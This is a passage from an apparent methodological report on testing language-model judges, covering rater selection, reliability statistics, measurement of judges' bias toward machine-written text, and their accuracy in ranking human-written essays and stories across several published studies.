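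The result for ChatGPT's stories comes from many readers but only three stories from each source. Two years earlier, the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that readers found ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. The models had improved by 2026, but using six different stories might also have changed the result.

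### Whose judgement should count

One position is that a text meant for readers should be judged by whether readers like it. The poet Dorothea Lasky took this view after an experiment in which participants preferred AI-generated poems to poems by well-known poets, including her. She said that if readers had a good experience with a poem, "I don't care who wrote it" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*). Readers often find machine-written stories easier to understand, and an expert who marks a story down for being too plain may be applying a standard its audience doesn't share.

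Experts also need to show that their judgement is better, and the professionals in the finance experiment did not. After reading a neutral summary, students and professionals both forecast the direction of the share price correctly 61% of the time. After reading an analysis, the students were right 46% of the time and the professionals 45%. Share prices over three days are hard for anyone to predict, so this is a harsh test of expertise. But the professionals may have preferred the analysts' reports because these were better, or because they looked like the reports professionals usually read.

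The case for experts is that they notice faults other readers miss. The human-written article on multilingual BERT, described earlier, left out the main idea of its subject, and a reader who doesn't know that idea can't notice that it is missing. Other faults appear only across many texts. StoryScope, a comparison of human and machine fiction covered in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, found that AI narrators explain a story's theme outright 77% of the time and that AI stories resemble one another more than human stories do. Someone who reads a single story for an experiment can enjoy it without knowing how similar the others are, but a magazine editor who reads many would soon notice.

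Ordinary readers can also mistake difficult writing for bad writing. In the poetry experiment, one participant complained that lines by T. S. Eliot made no sense and could not have come from someone with feelings. That complaint is good evidence of how the poem affected the reader, but not of how well Eliot wrote.

People can also like a text without benefiting from it. The students rated GPT-4's analyses 4.06 out of 5 for usefulness on average, although their forecasts were less accurate after reading an analysis than before. The accuracy figures combine GPT-4's analyses with the analysts' reports, so we can't tell which did more harm. The students were also more easily swayed by bad news than the professionals. When GPT-4, in the role of an analyst, argued that a share would fall, the students changed their forecasts half the time and the professionals 17% of the time.

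Readers are the best judges of whether they enjoyed or understood a text, while experts are the best judges of whether it is accurate, complete or original. Using a single score for "overall quality" means choosing between the two groups, which separate scores would avoid.

### Matching the raters to the decision

For grading, the model's marks should match those of the teachers or examiners who would otherwise have marked the work, using the same marking scheme. It doesn't matter whether the public would enjoy the essays. If some students hand in machine-written work, a model that matches non-experts' preferences could rank it above essays their classmates wrote themselves, even though a teacher would have ranked them the other way round.

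A publisher has at least two questions about a popular history book. Historians should judge whether it is sound, and the sort of people who buy popular history should judge whether people will finish it. The publisher could use a separate model judge for each question, with its own raters. The choice of raters matters most when a model judge filters submissions before an editor sees them. A judge with a bias like the one in the five-sentence stories would leave out the better human stories and fill the shortlist with machine-written work that the editor would reject.

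In product testing, the natural raters are the product's users, and their behaviour can be more informative than their opinions. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which most people said they preferred a human-written story. Yet most of them spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-generated as on one labelled as human-written. If bad advice could cost users money or harm their health, experts have to rate the product too, because users may like answers that mislead them.

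Raters' own descriptions of their expertise are not enough to select them by. Il Foglio reports that in a second experiment by Sears and Weisberg, with about 900 people, those who claimed a literary background were worse than others at telling human stories from machine-written ones. Telling who or what wrote a story is a different skill from judging its quality, but the result is still a reason to check claims of expertise. It is safer to give candidates a few trial texts with faults that specialists have already identified, and to see whether they find them.

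### How many raters, and how many texts

The number of raters depends on how much they disagree. Averaging several people's scores cancels out some of their individual quirks, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater's scores, for which Krippendorff's alpha is a rough substitute, and k is the number of raters per text. R is the reliability of their average, which is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of that size. Applying the formula to the five finance professionals gives the panel needed for a reliability of 0.8, a common target:

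| Quality | Alpha among professionals | Raters needed per text |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.77 | 2 |
| Logic | 0.39 | 7 |
| Convincingness | 0.32 | 9 |
| Usefulness | 0.17 | 20 |

Few projects can afford 20 financial professionals per text, and with a smaller panel even a perfect judge can look mediocre. Suppose a judge knew the exact average score the whole profession would give each analysis. Its correlation with a small panel's average would still be only about √R, because the panel's average is an imprecise measure of the profession's view. For usefulness, √R is 0.54 with two raters and 0.90 with twenty. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from a nearly perfect judge if the panel has two raters, or from a poor one if it has twenty.

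For the same reason, a judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another without having better judgement than they do. Two professionals' usefulness scores would have a correlation of about 0.17, but the flawless judge's scores would have a correlation of √0.17, or about 0.41, with either professional's, because only one set of scores in that comparison contains a person's quirks.

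To measure a source gap, it is usually better to add texts than raters. If there are n texts from each source and k different raters for each text, the standard error of the gap, or the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw, is

√(2(σ_t²/n + σ_e²/(nk)))

where σ_t is the standard deviation of quality among texts from the same source, and σ_e is the standard deviation of individual ratings around a text's average. Suppose that σ_t is 0.5 points and σ_e is 1 point. Three stories from each source with 280 readers per story, about the size of the Villanova experiment, give a standard error of 0.41 points. A hundred stories from each source with three readers per story give 0.11, with little more than a third as many ratings.

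A reasonable plan is to start with a pilot of about 30 texts, each rated by three to five people, and compute alpha separately for each criterion. If the goal is to compare human and machine writing on average, most of the remaining budget should go to new texts with two or three raters each. If the judge has to rank individual texts, each text in the test needs enough raters for their average rating to be reliable.

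### When the raters disagree

Adding raters helps only with some kinds of disagreement. To find out which kind they have, researchers should ask raters to score the texts independently, give brief reasons, and rescore a few of the texts some weeks later. A rater whose two scores for the same text differ widely is careless, tired or unsure what the criterion means. Raters who repeat their own scores but differ from one another may be applying the criterion differently, and their reasons will often show this. For example, one teacher may take "coherence" to include spelling while another ignores it. Discussing a few examples and defining the criterion more clearly can settle such differences, and the raters should then score fresh texts.

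The remaining disagreement is a difference in taste or professional opinion, and it is part of what the judge has to match. Selecting raters who agree, as Gao and colleagues did, hides this difference, and averaging can too. The experts and non-experts who rated the five-sentence stories both saw a large difference between human and machine stories, but they disagreed about its direction. A panel with equal numbers of each would have had a source gap of −0.03, which would have made it appear that people saw no difference.

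A panel of experts can also be split in this way. In the finance study, the three most experienced professionals rated GPT-4's analyses 1.51 points lower on average for usefulness than the analysts' reports, but their agreement (alpha) was only 0.03. If all three had strongly preferred the analysts' reports, they should have agreed more, so perhaps only one or two of them had that preference. Reporting the gap between human and machine text for each rater, as well as for the group, would settle this.

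If groups of readers really do have different preferences, the developer can choose one group as the standard, test the judge separately against each, or have the judge predict what share of readers will prefer each text. When 60% of raters prefer text A and 40% prefer text B, a judge that gives a single verdict can match a randomly chosen rater at most 60% of the time, by picking A. Two randomly chosen raters will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

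How often raters agree with each other sets an upper limit on how often any judge can agree with them. If every verdict is treated as a choice between two drafts, the limit for the literature reviews is about 67% on research suggestions, where the experts often disagreed, and 92% on overall usefulness. Qwen3 agreed with the experts about equally often on both questions (62.0% and 60.6%), so it came close to the limit on research suggestions but fell far below it on overall usefulness.

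## Testing whether the judge favours machine-written text

A developer who has chosen a group of raters can measure the judge's machine-text bias with a small experiment. The raters and the judge score the same human-written and machine-written texts without knowing which is which, and the developer compares their source gaps. Many studies that seem to show the bias report only the judge's gap. Where both gaps are known, judges usually favour machine-written text, but the bias ranges from nothing to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the material.

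### Running the test

The human and machine texts need to cover the same topics. If the human texts answer a known brief, such as an essay question, the developer can give the models the same brief. Otherwise someone has to reconstruct a brief from each human text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) did this for product advertisements. GPT-4 reduced each seller's description to a list of features, and five models then wrote new descriptions from that list.

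The human and machine texts should also be matched for length. When the same team asked models to write abstracts of scientific papers, the results were two to three times as long as the originals until the prompt included a word limit. The machine texts should come from the models whose writing the judge will rate in use. At least one of those models should come from a different developer than the judge, since otherwise self-preference could be mistaken for a bias towards machine text in general.

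The people and the judge then rate every text on the same criteria and scale. The people see the texts in shuffled order, with nothing to indicate the source, and the judge receives each text in a fresh request.

For each text, let d be the judge's score minus the people's average score. The machine-text bias is

B = (mean of d over the machine texts) − (mean of d over the human texts)

This gives the same number as subtracting the people's source gap from the judge's. A judge that is simply generous adds the same amount to every d, and the generosity cancels out. Working text by text also gives the standard error of the bias:

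SE = √(s_M²/n_M + s_H²/n_H)

Here s_M and s_H are the standard deviations of d among the machine and human texts, and n_M and n_H are the numbers of texts. A bias more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance. If both standard deviations are one point, 100 texts from each source give a standard error of 0.14, and the test will detect a true bias of 0.4 points about four times in five. Detecting a bias of 0.2 points equally reliably takes four times as many texts. When every topic has one text from each source, the developer can remove some of the variation between topics by analysing the difference in d within each topic.

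### When the machine text is better

Suppose a judge gives machine texts an average of 4.2 and human texts 3.6, a source gap of +0.6. If the raters' gap is also +0.6, the bias is zero. If the raters' gap is −0.2, the bias is +0.8. If the raters' gap is +1.0, the bias is −0.4, so the judge undervalues machine texts even though it scores them higher than human texts. The judge's scores are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them alone which case applies.

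A judge can strongly favour machine-written text without obviously being wrong, as a recent experiment on peer review shows. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University collected 134 reviews of 124 unpublished papers from well-paid experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews in both orders. When GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

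Most of GPT-5.5's preference for the AI reviews was probably justified. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs blind and also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones. Without this evidence, GPT-5.5's result would look much like Qwen3's near-total rejection of human literature reviews.

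Ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate bias on top of that. The judge chose the AI review over 98% of the time. Even if the editors had chosen it in all ten pairs, their rate over many papers could be as low as 74%, because a 74% rate would still produce ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

A developer also can't assume that the editors' preference holds elsewhere. Dolan mentions two other comparisons from 2026 with differing results. On 119 manuscripts at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. On 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above human ones on five of seven criteria.

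### Two hundred short stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, published average scores from both people and a judge, which makes it possible to work through the whole calculation. They used 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users write fiction in response to one another's ideas, and 20 stories from each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3). The 115 human raters ranged from professors to readers with no academic background. They completed 441 evaluations, about 2.2 per story, scoring 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The judge, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, rated each quality in a separate request and repeated the whole exercise three times.

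Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased in favour of machine-written stories. Their averages give these gaps:

| Quality | People's source gap | Judge's source gap | Machine-text bias | Standard error of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | +0.23 | +0.55 | +0.32 | 0.15 |
| Effectiveness | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.23 | 0.13 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.23 | 0.13 |
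| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 | +0.38 | 0.15 |
| Flexibility | +0.19 | +0.64 | +0.45 | 0.14 |
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 | +0.55 | 0.17 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 | +0.26 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.45 | 0.27 |
| Value | +0.18 | +0.35 | +0.17 | 0.15 |
| Overall creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

The last column combines the paper's four standard errors for each quality. This assumes that the people's scores and the judge's are independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty a little.

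The bias is positive on nine of the 11 qualities and averages 0.26 points. It exceeds two standard errors on authenticity, fluency, flexibility and novelty, and falls just short on originality. The 11 results are not independent, because they come from the same stories, and people who liked a story tended to score it well on everything. The results are still fair evidence of a moderate bias. The average bias is much smaller than the 3.10-point gap between LLM judges and experts on the five-sentence stories, and smaller than the 0.66-point gap between LLM judges and non-experts.

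Tutone and colleagues base their stronger conclusion on significance tests. The judge's source gap was statistically significant on all 11 qualities, while the people's was significant only on authenticity and elaboration, both times in favour of the machine stories. But even a small gap can be significant if the scores hardly vary. On overall creativity, the gaps were nearly the same, 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the people, but only the judge's was significant (p = 0.004, compared with p = 0.569), because the judge gave almost every story a 5. To show a bias, a study has to test the difference between the two gaps.

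### No room at the top of the scale

The judge gave every machine story the maximum score of 5 on six qualities, including creativity and elaboration. Its source gap on each quality could therefore be at most 5 minus its average for human stories. On elaboration that average was 4.86, so the gap could be at most 0.14, while the gap in people's ratings was 0.37. The bias of −0.23 therefore doesn't show that the judge undervalued the detail in machine stories, because it couldn't score them any higher. For the same reason, the judge could favour machine text more strongly than the table suggests on all six qualities.

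A partial remedy is to divide each gap by the standard deviation of the same rater's scores. If the published standard errors are based on 100 stories from each source, the standard deviation of originality scores for human stories was 0.6 for the judge and 0.9 for the human raters. The gap on originality is then about 0.53 standard deviations for the judge and 0.06 for the human raters. On creativity, the gaps are 0.25 and 0.12, which suggests some bias where the raw scores show none. On elaboration, they are 0.35 and 0.41, so most of the apparent bias against machine stories disappears.

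These adjusted figures are fragile because a ceiling effect leaves little variation in the judge's scores. On creativity, the judge deducted only about ten points in total across all 100 human stories, and a few low-scoring stories could account for most of them. The spread in the human raters' scores includes a good deal of random disagreement, since each story had only two or three raters, and this makes the gap in their ratings look smaller in standard deviations.

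The judge's instructions may have caused the ceiling effect. They reserved a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality being rated, but a competent story can easily contain clear evidence of creativity without being especially creative. Keeping the top score for unusually good stories might have spread the scores out. A developer whose pilot scores average 4.9 should change the scale or the descriptions of its levels and rerun the judge before calculating any bias.

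### Were the stories comparable?

The machine stories were written from different prompts than the human ones. Both sets of prompts were drawn at random from the same large collection, so neither source had a systematic advantage, but one may have got better prompts by chance. Subtracting one gap from the other removes part of this problem. If the machine stories happened to have more promising premises, both the people and the judge would tend to score them higher, and the effect on the bias would largely cancel unless the premise affected the judge's scores more than people's. Length poses the same problem, because the models were told to write 200–500 words, while Tutone and colleagues mention no limit for the human stories.

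Translation is a more serious concern. About 91% of the raters were native speakers of Italian, and they could read each story in English or Italian. The models that wrote the machine stories also translated them, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore rating a person's plot in a model's sentences. If Gemini smoothed out awkward prose, it would have raised people's scores for the human stories and narrowed their source gap. A judge working from the English originals would then look more biased than it was. A clumsy translation would have the opposite effect. The researchers recorded the language of each evaluation, so they could calculate people's gap from the English readings alone, though there may be too few for a precise estimate.

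The judge also saw each story without its prompt. Tutone and colleagues defined usefulness as how well a story answered its prompt, so the judge could only guess at it. Its scores varied most for usefulness, and the bias of 0.45 there is less than two standard errors from zero.

The experiment measured a single judge's bias towards machine-written text in general. The paper calls this bias self-preference, but no Meta model wrote any of the stories. Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that other judges may differ.

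Even a perfect correction for the bias would not have made this judge a good substitute for people. Among the human stories, Kendall's tau between its scores and the people's was 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11 qualities, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The ceiling effect and the small number of ratings per story both lower these figures. But subtracting 0.26 points from the judge's surprise score for every machine story would match the people's average gap and still give almost no indication of which human stories surprised them.

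### Choosing between products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues tested for this bias with side-by-side choices between descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person and others by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The same five models chose between the human description and a machine-written one when asked to recommend a product to buy, a paper to include in a literature review, or a film to purchase. Research assistants made the same kinds of choice for the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

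When judges choose between versions of a text instead of scoring them, the equivalent of machine-text bias is the share of cases in which the models chose the machine version minus the share in which people did. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) confirm that they define the bias this way in their response to critics, *Reply to Yu et al*.

| Material | Machine version by | People chose it | Models chose it | Difference (points) |
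|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Film plots | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Film plots | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The evidence is strongest for products, where people usually chose the human-written description and models usually chose the machine-written one. Weak human writing is an unlikely explanation, since people preferred it, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions. Both descriptions advertised the same product, so the models could not have spotted a better product that people missed. A model that favours one wording so heavily could easily recommend the worse of two different products because a language model wrote its advertisement.

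The results for abstracts and films are less certain. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of material. If individuals' rates of choosing the machine version typically differ from the average by about 15 points, the average for six people has a standard error of about 6 points. Differences of 11 to 17 points are roughly two to three standard errors from zero, even before allowing for the models' own variability, while the 53-point difference for products is far larger than chance would explain. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), called the result for abstracts inconclusive because people liked GPT-4's abstracts too. The later version rightly counts only how much more the models favoured the machine version than people did, but six people are too few to measure a small difference well.

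How a study counts ties can also matter when the difference is small. People could say they had no preference, while Laurito and colleagues left out any model answer that made no clear choice. In the 2024 version, people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The researchers included these ties in the total, so GPT-4's share was 60%. Leaving them out, as they did for the models, gives 65%. For product descriptions, leaving out ties would raise people's rate of choosing GPT-4's text only from 28% to 30%. If the researchers counted ties the same way in 2025, the reported differences between models and people for abstracts and films are somewhat too large.

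The human and machine film summaries were also less closely matched than the other pairs of texts. The models wrote abstracts from the full papers and advertisements from lists of features, but they wrote film summaries from only the title and year. A machine summary could therefore describe different events from the human one, and a preference for it might reflect those events as much as the writing.

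### Position can hide a bias

Showing each pair in both orders prevents a judge's habit of choosing the first or second text from helping one source. It doesn't remove the habit from the results, however. Suppose position decides a share s of the pairs, and the judge chooses the machine text in a share c of the rest. Over both orders, its observed rate of choosing machine text will be

s/2 + (1 − s)c

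Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text regardless of its source in 80% of cases and picks the machine text in 90% of the rest. If the machine text comes first half the time, the model picks it 58% of the time overall (0.40 + 0.18), which looks like a slight preference.

Position affected the real judges' choices to very different degrees. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the 21,828 valid choices in the study's public data. In the records that included which position the model had chosen, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, depending on the judge and the writer, with a median of 40%. If position decided 40% of the items, a judge that chose machine text in 83% of the remaining pairs would have an observed rate of only 70%. Laurito and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the models' preference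 in some comparisons. A developer should report how often the judge chose the machine text in both orders, the human text in both, and a different text each time.

The preference also varied with the model that wrote the text. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than people did, at rates from 77% to 95%. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the rates ranged from 55% to 76%. Żatuchin, who discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, did not detect any extra preference among the models for their own descriptions. The bias therefore seems to depend on which model writes the text, so a developer who has tested a judge on one model's writing should test it again when a new model comes into use. These figures are already old, since all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

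### Student essays and job applications

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) compares carefully matched texts but lacks the human ratings needed to measure a bias in the judge. The researchers started with 1,375 student essays on either car-free cities or the US Electoral College. GPT-5-mini wrote the same number of essays from the same instructions. It also revised each student's essay in three ways, with prompts ranging from a general request for improvement to an instruction to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then rated structural features such as the depth of the argument. The researchers report that revision substantially improved quality but made the essays more alike.

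The essay collection has no quality ratings from teachers, so there is no human source gap to subtract. The gains could be real, or GPT-5 could prefer the prose of a closely related model. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025), who found that essay scorers based on language models tend to rate GPT's writing higher than people's. They therefore focus on how much the scores vary within each group of essays rather than on the average.

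This deals with a judge that adds half a point to every machine-written essay, but not with one whose scores bunch at the top of the scale. The judge in the story experiment gave all 100 machine stories the same creativity score, although five different models had written them. Anyone relying on those scores would conclude that the stories were equally creative. In the essay study, revision removed 70–78% of the variation in how the essays were held together. Some of that loss could be a ceiling effect if the revised essays scored close to the maximum. Teachers could check by marking perhaps 100 student essays and their revised versions blind. Their marks would show whether the revised essays were better and more alike, and would also provide the missing source gap.

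Research on hiring has concentrated on whether models favour their own writing, a narrower question than whether they favour machine-written text in general. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied this self-preference in models that screen job applicants, and according to Żatuchin's summary, its size varied by model. To measure the general bias, an employer could have several models rewrite real résumés without changing any facts, then have both recruiters and the judge rate the originals and the rewrites. Each recruiter should see only one version of a given résumé so that they don't recognise the candidate.

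The candidate's qualifications are the same in both versions, so any source gap comes from the writing. Recruiters may reasonably give some credit for a clearer résumé, and the judge's bias is any extra credit it gives beyond that. Laurito and colleagues warn that such a bias would put applicants who cannot or will not pay for a good model at a disadvantage to those who do.

### Testing newer judges on graded work

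Researchers can test newer judges on work whose quality people have already assessed. The research group Epoch AI has tried recent models on its own staff's tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which they grade by the standard they apply to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard.

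A test of judges could pair a model's output that fell short of Epoch's standard with an employee's work that met it on the same task. If a judge chose the model's output, better quality could not explain the choice, at least by that standard.

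## Testing whether the judge can rank human-written texts

A judge with no bias for or against machine-written text can still rank human-written texts in the wrong order. GPT-4's higher scores for human-written articles that people disliked were weak evidence of this problem. Later studies tested for it more directly and got very uneven results. In one study, three models ranked psychology assignments at one university about as well as a second marker might, but did much worse at two others.

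### Running the test

The test uses only human-written texts on the same task. If the texts come from several tasks, the developer should compute the correlation within each task and average the results. Purely human texts are harder to find than they used to be. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 88% of UK undergraduates had used AI for assessed work, so a good deal of recent coursework was probably written partly by AI. Supervised exams and work from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are safer.

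The judge and two or three of the chosen raters score every text, as in the test for machine-text bias. The developer then computes Spearman's rho between the judge and each rater, and between every pair of raters. Suppose three teachers' correlations with one another average 0.60. A judge whose correlations with the same teachers average 0.58 ranks the essays about as well as a fourth teacher would, while a judge that averages 0.30 does not. If the teachers' correlations with one another also average only 0.30, the judge is no worse than a teacher, but a single ranking from either is too unreliable to use alone.

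A hundred texts give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the observed correlation is 0.50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. With 400 texts, it narrows to 0.42–0.57. Because the judge and the raters score the same texts, the developer can measure the difference between their correlations more precisely by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the texts, with replacement, and recomputing both correlations for each sample.

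### Why the range of quality matters

The texts should cover the full range of quality that the judge will meet in use, because a narrow range lowers the correlation even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose teachers rank nine essays from best to worst, and the judge is never more than two places out:

| | Strong essays | Middling essays | Weak essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' rank | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
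| Judge's rank | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 9, 8, 7 |

Rho is 0.8 over all nine essays but −1 over the three middling essays alone, although the judge's ranks are the same in both calculations. The judge can tell strong essays from weak ones but can't correctly rank essays of similar quality.

Real judges rarely fail so neatly, and a standard formula gives the usual size of the effect. If the correlation is r in the full sample, and a narrower sample has u times the standard deviation in quality, the expected correlation there is

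r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are as large in the narrow sample as in the full one. Strictly, it applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but it is close enough for rho. A correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.55 if the spread of quality halves, and to 0.32 if the spread falls to a quarter of its original size.

The raters' correlation with one another falls too, which is a good reason to report it alongside the judge's. Conversely, a developer who tests the judge on only excellent and terrible essays will get a high correlation, but it will be little evidence of how well the judge can rank essays from a class in which most students deserve a B.

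### What JUDGE-BENCH measured

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that judges rate human text well. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. Bavaresco and colleagues gave 11 models the human raters' instructions wherever these were available, and measured agreement by Cohen's kappa for categorical answers and Spearman's rho for graded scores. On both measures, every model agreed with people more on human language than on machine output.

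If this held for essays and stories, ranking human text would be the easier part of a judge's work. But the datasets of human language ask for something quite different from an assessment of writing:

| Source | What people judged | GPT-4o's agreement with them |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Whether a sentence is grammatical | κ = 0.34 |
| Human | Whether a sentence contains a given construction | κ = 0.47 |
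| Human | Whether a message to a chatbot is toxic or tries to get round its safety rules | κ = 0.49 |
| Human | How plausible a reply is in a written or telephone conversation | ρ = 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Machine | Quality of recipes | ρ = 0.78 |
| Machine | Quality of news summaries, in two datasets | ρ = 0.59 and 0.35 |
| Machine | Quality of translations, in four datasets | ρ = 0.17 to 0.63 |
| Machine | Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | κ = −0.24 to −0.20 |

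None of the purely human datasets asks how good a piece of writing is. The result for graded scores rests on 200 conversational replies.

For categorical ratings, much of the difference comes from the safety ratings in the last row. The models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe", so they agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Among the datasets that clearly come from a single source, GPT-4o's average kappa is 0.43 for human language and 0.20 for machine text. Without the safety ratings, the average for machine text rises to 0.41. For Llama 3.1 70B, the order reverses, with 0.38 for human language and 0.44 for machine text.

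For graded scores, people also agreed with one another more on the conversational replies (alpha of 0.57 and 0.59) than on any of the machine-text datasets with several raters (0.09–0.50). To account for this, Bavaresco and colleagues estimate an upper bound from the correlation between one rater's scores and the average of all the raters. GPT-4o reached 83–87% of that bound on the conversational replies and 78–120% on four machine-text datasets, so relative to the bound it no longer has an advantage on human language.

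The upper bound is inflated because each rater's scores are part of the average that they are compared with. If three raters scored entirely at random, each would still correlate at about 0.58 (√⅓) with the average of the three. The upper bound of 0.62 for one set of summaries and one set of translations is barely higher, and alpha for those raters was only 0.11 and 0.09. Developers can easily make the same mistake by accident, and should leave a rater's scores out of the average that the rater is compared with.

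A judge can overrate machine-written texts as a group and still rank them correctly. The weaker results on machine text therefore don't necessarily fit with other evidence that models favour their own output, though Bavaresco and colleagues suggest they do.

### Student essays

Essay marking is a more direct test. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. The most common measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

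κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij

O_ij is the share of essays that received mark i from one rater and j from the other, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across 38 studies, and many values fell below 0.70, a common standard for automated scoring. Within one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and set of essays. Another 22 studies reported correlations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.91.

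Agreement tended to be higher on well-known public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work. The public essays may have a wider range of quality, or the models may have been trained on them. Either way, good results on a public collection don't reliably predict how well a judge will do in a particular school. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old.

Weighted kappa, like ordinary kappa, falls when a judge marks harshly as well as when it ranks poorly. When Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 points to all of one model's marks, its kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.46, although the ranking of the essays stayed the same. Researchers who want to know whether a judge can rank essays should also report a rank correlation.

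*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI and Google models on 1,545 trial exams from Estonia, each marked by two people. Essays could earn up to 27 points, with up to three for each of nine criteria. For 15-year-olds' essays, GPT-4o's scores differed from the mean of the two human marks by 2.66 points on average. For essays from the final year of school, GPT-4.1's scores differed by 4.97 points, mostly because it was too generous.

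Karjus and colleagues conclude that models perform comparably to human markers and always stay within the range of human scores, but in their own figures, between 36% and 68% of the models' totals fell within that range, depending on the model and school year. The range is also generous, because it runs from the sum of the lower marks on the nine criteria to the sum of the higher marks. If two markers differ by one point on four criteria, with each marking higher on two, they give the essay the same total but produce a range four points wide.

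The Estonian study reports no rank correlations, and a small average error doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If the human totals followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, a judge that gave every essay the average human mark would be off by only about 4 points on average. The human marks are imperfect too. In the real 2024 final-year exam, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker because the first two differed by more than 30%.

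*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 101 exams with a five-grade scale. The models' final grades matched the examiner's in at most 32.8% of exams, compared with the 20% expected from picking grades at random. One of the models, Mixtral, gave almost every exam the middle grade.

In the set-up with the most exact matches to the examiner's grades, Llama 3.3 70B reasoned step by step after seeing a good, an average and a bad example, and its weighted kappa was 0.23. Showing the same model the single most similar exam gave slightly fewer exact matches (30.8%) but better overall agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.48. These are the best results from many set-ups, most of which Kubesch and colleagues ran only once, so luck probably raised them a little. On the other hand, agreement may have been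 lower because the scanned exams contained text-recognition errors that the models could mistake for the students' own, and because only one examiner had marked each exam. The study is better evidence against using small open-weight models for this exam than against language-model marking in general.

### The same models at three universities

Corsi and colleagues used more recent models on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. For each model they chose the best of 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, then tested it on the remaining 608. These are the rank correlations with the official marks:

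| University | Standard deviation of human marks | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 9.0 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Nottingham | 7.0 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 11.2 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

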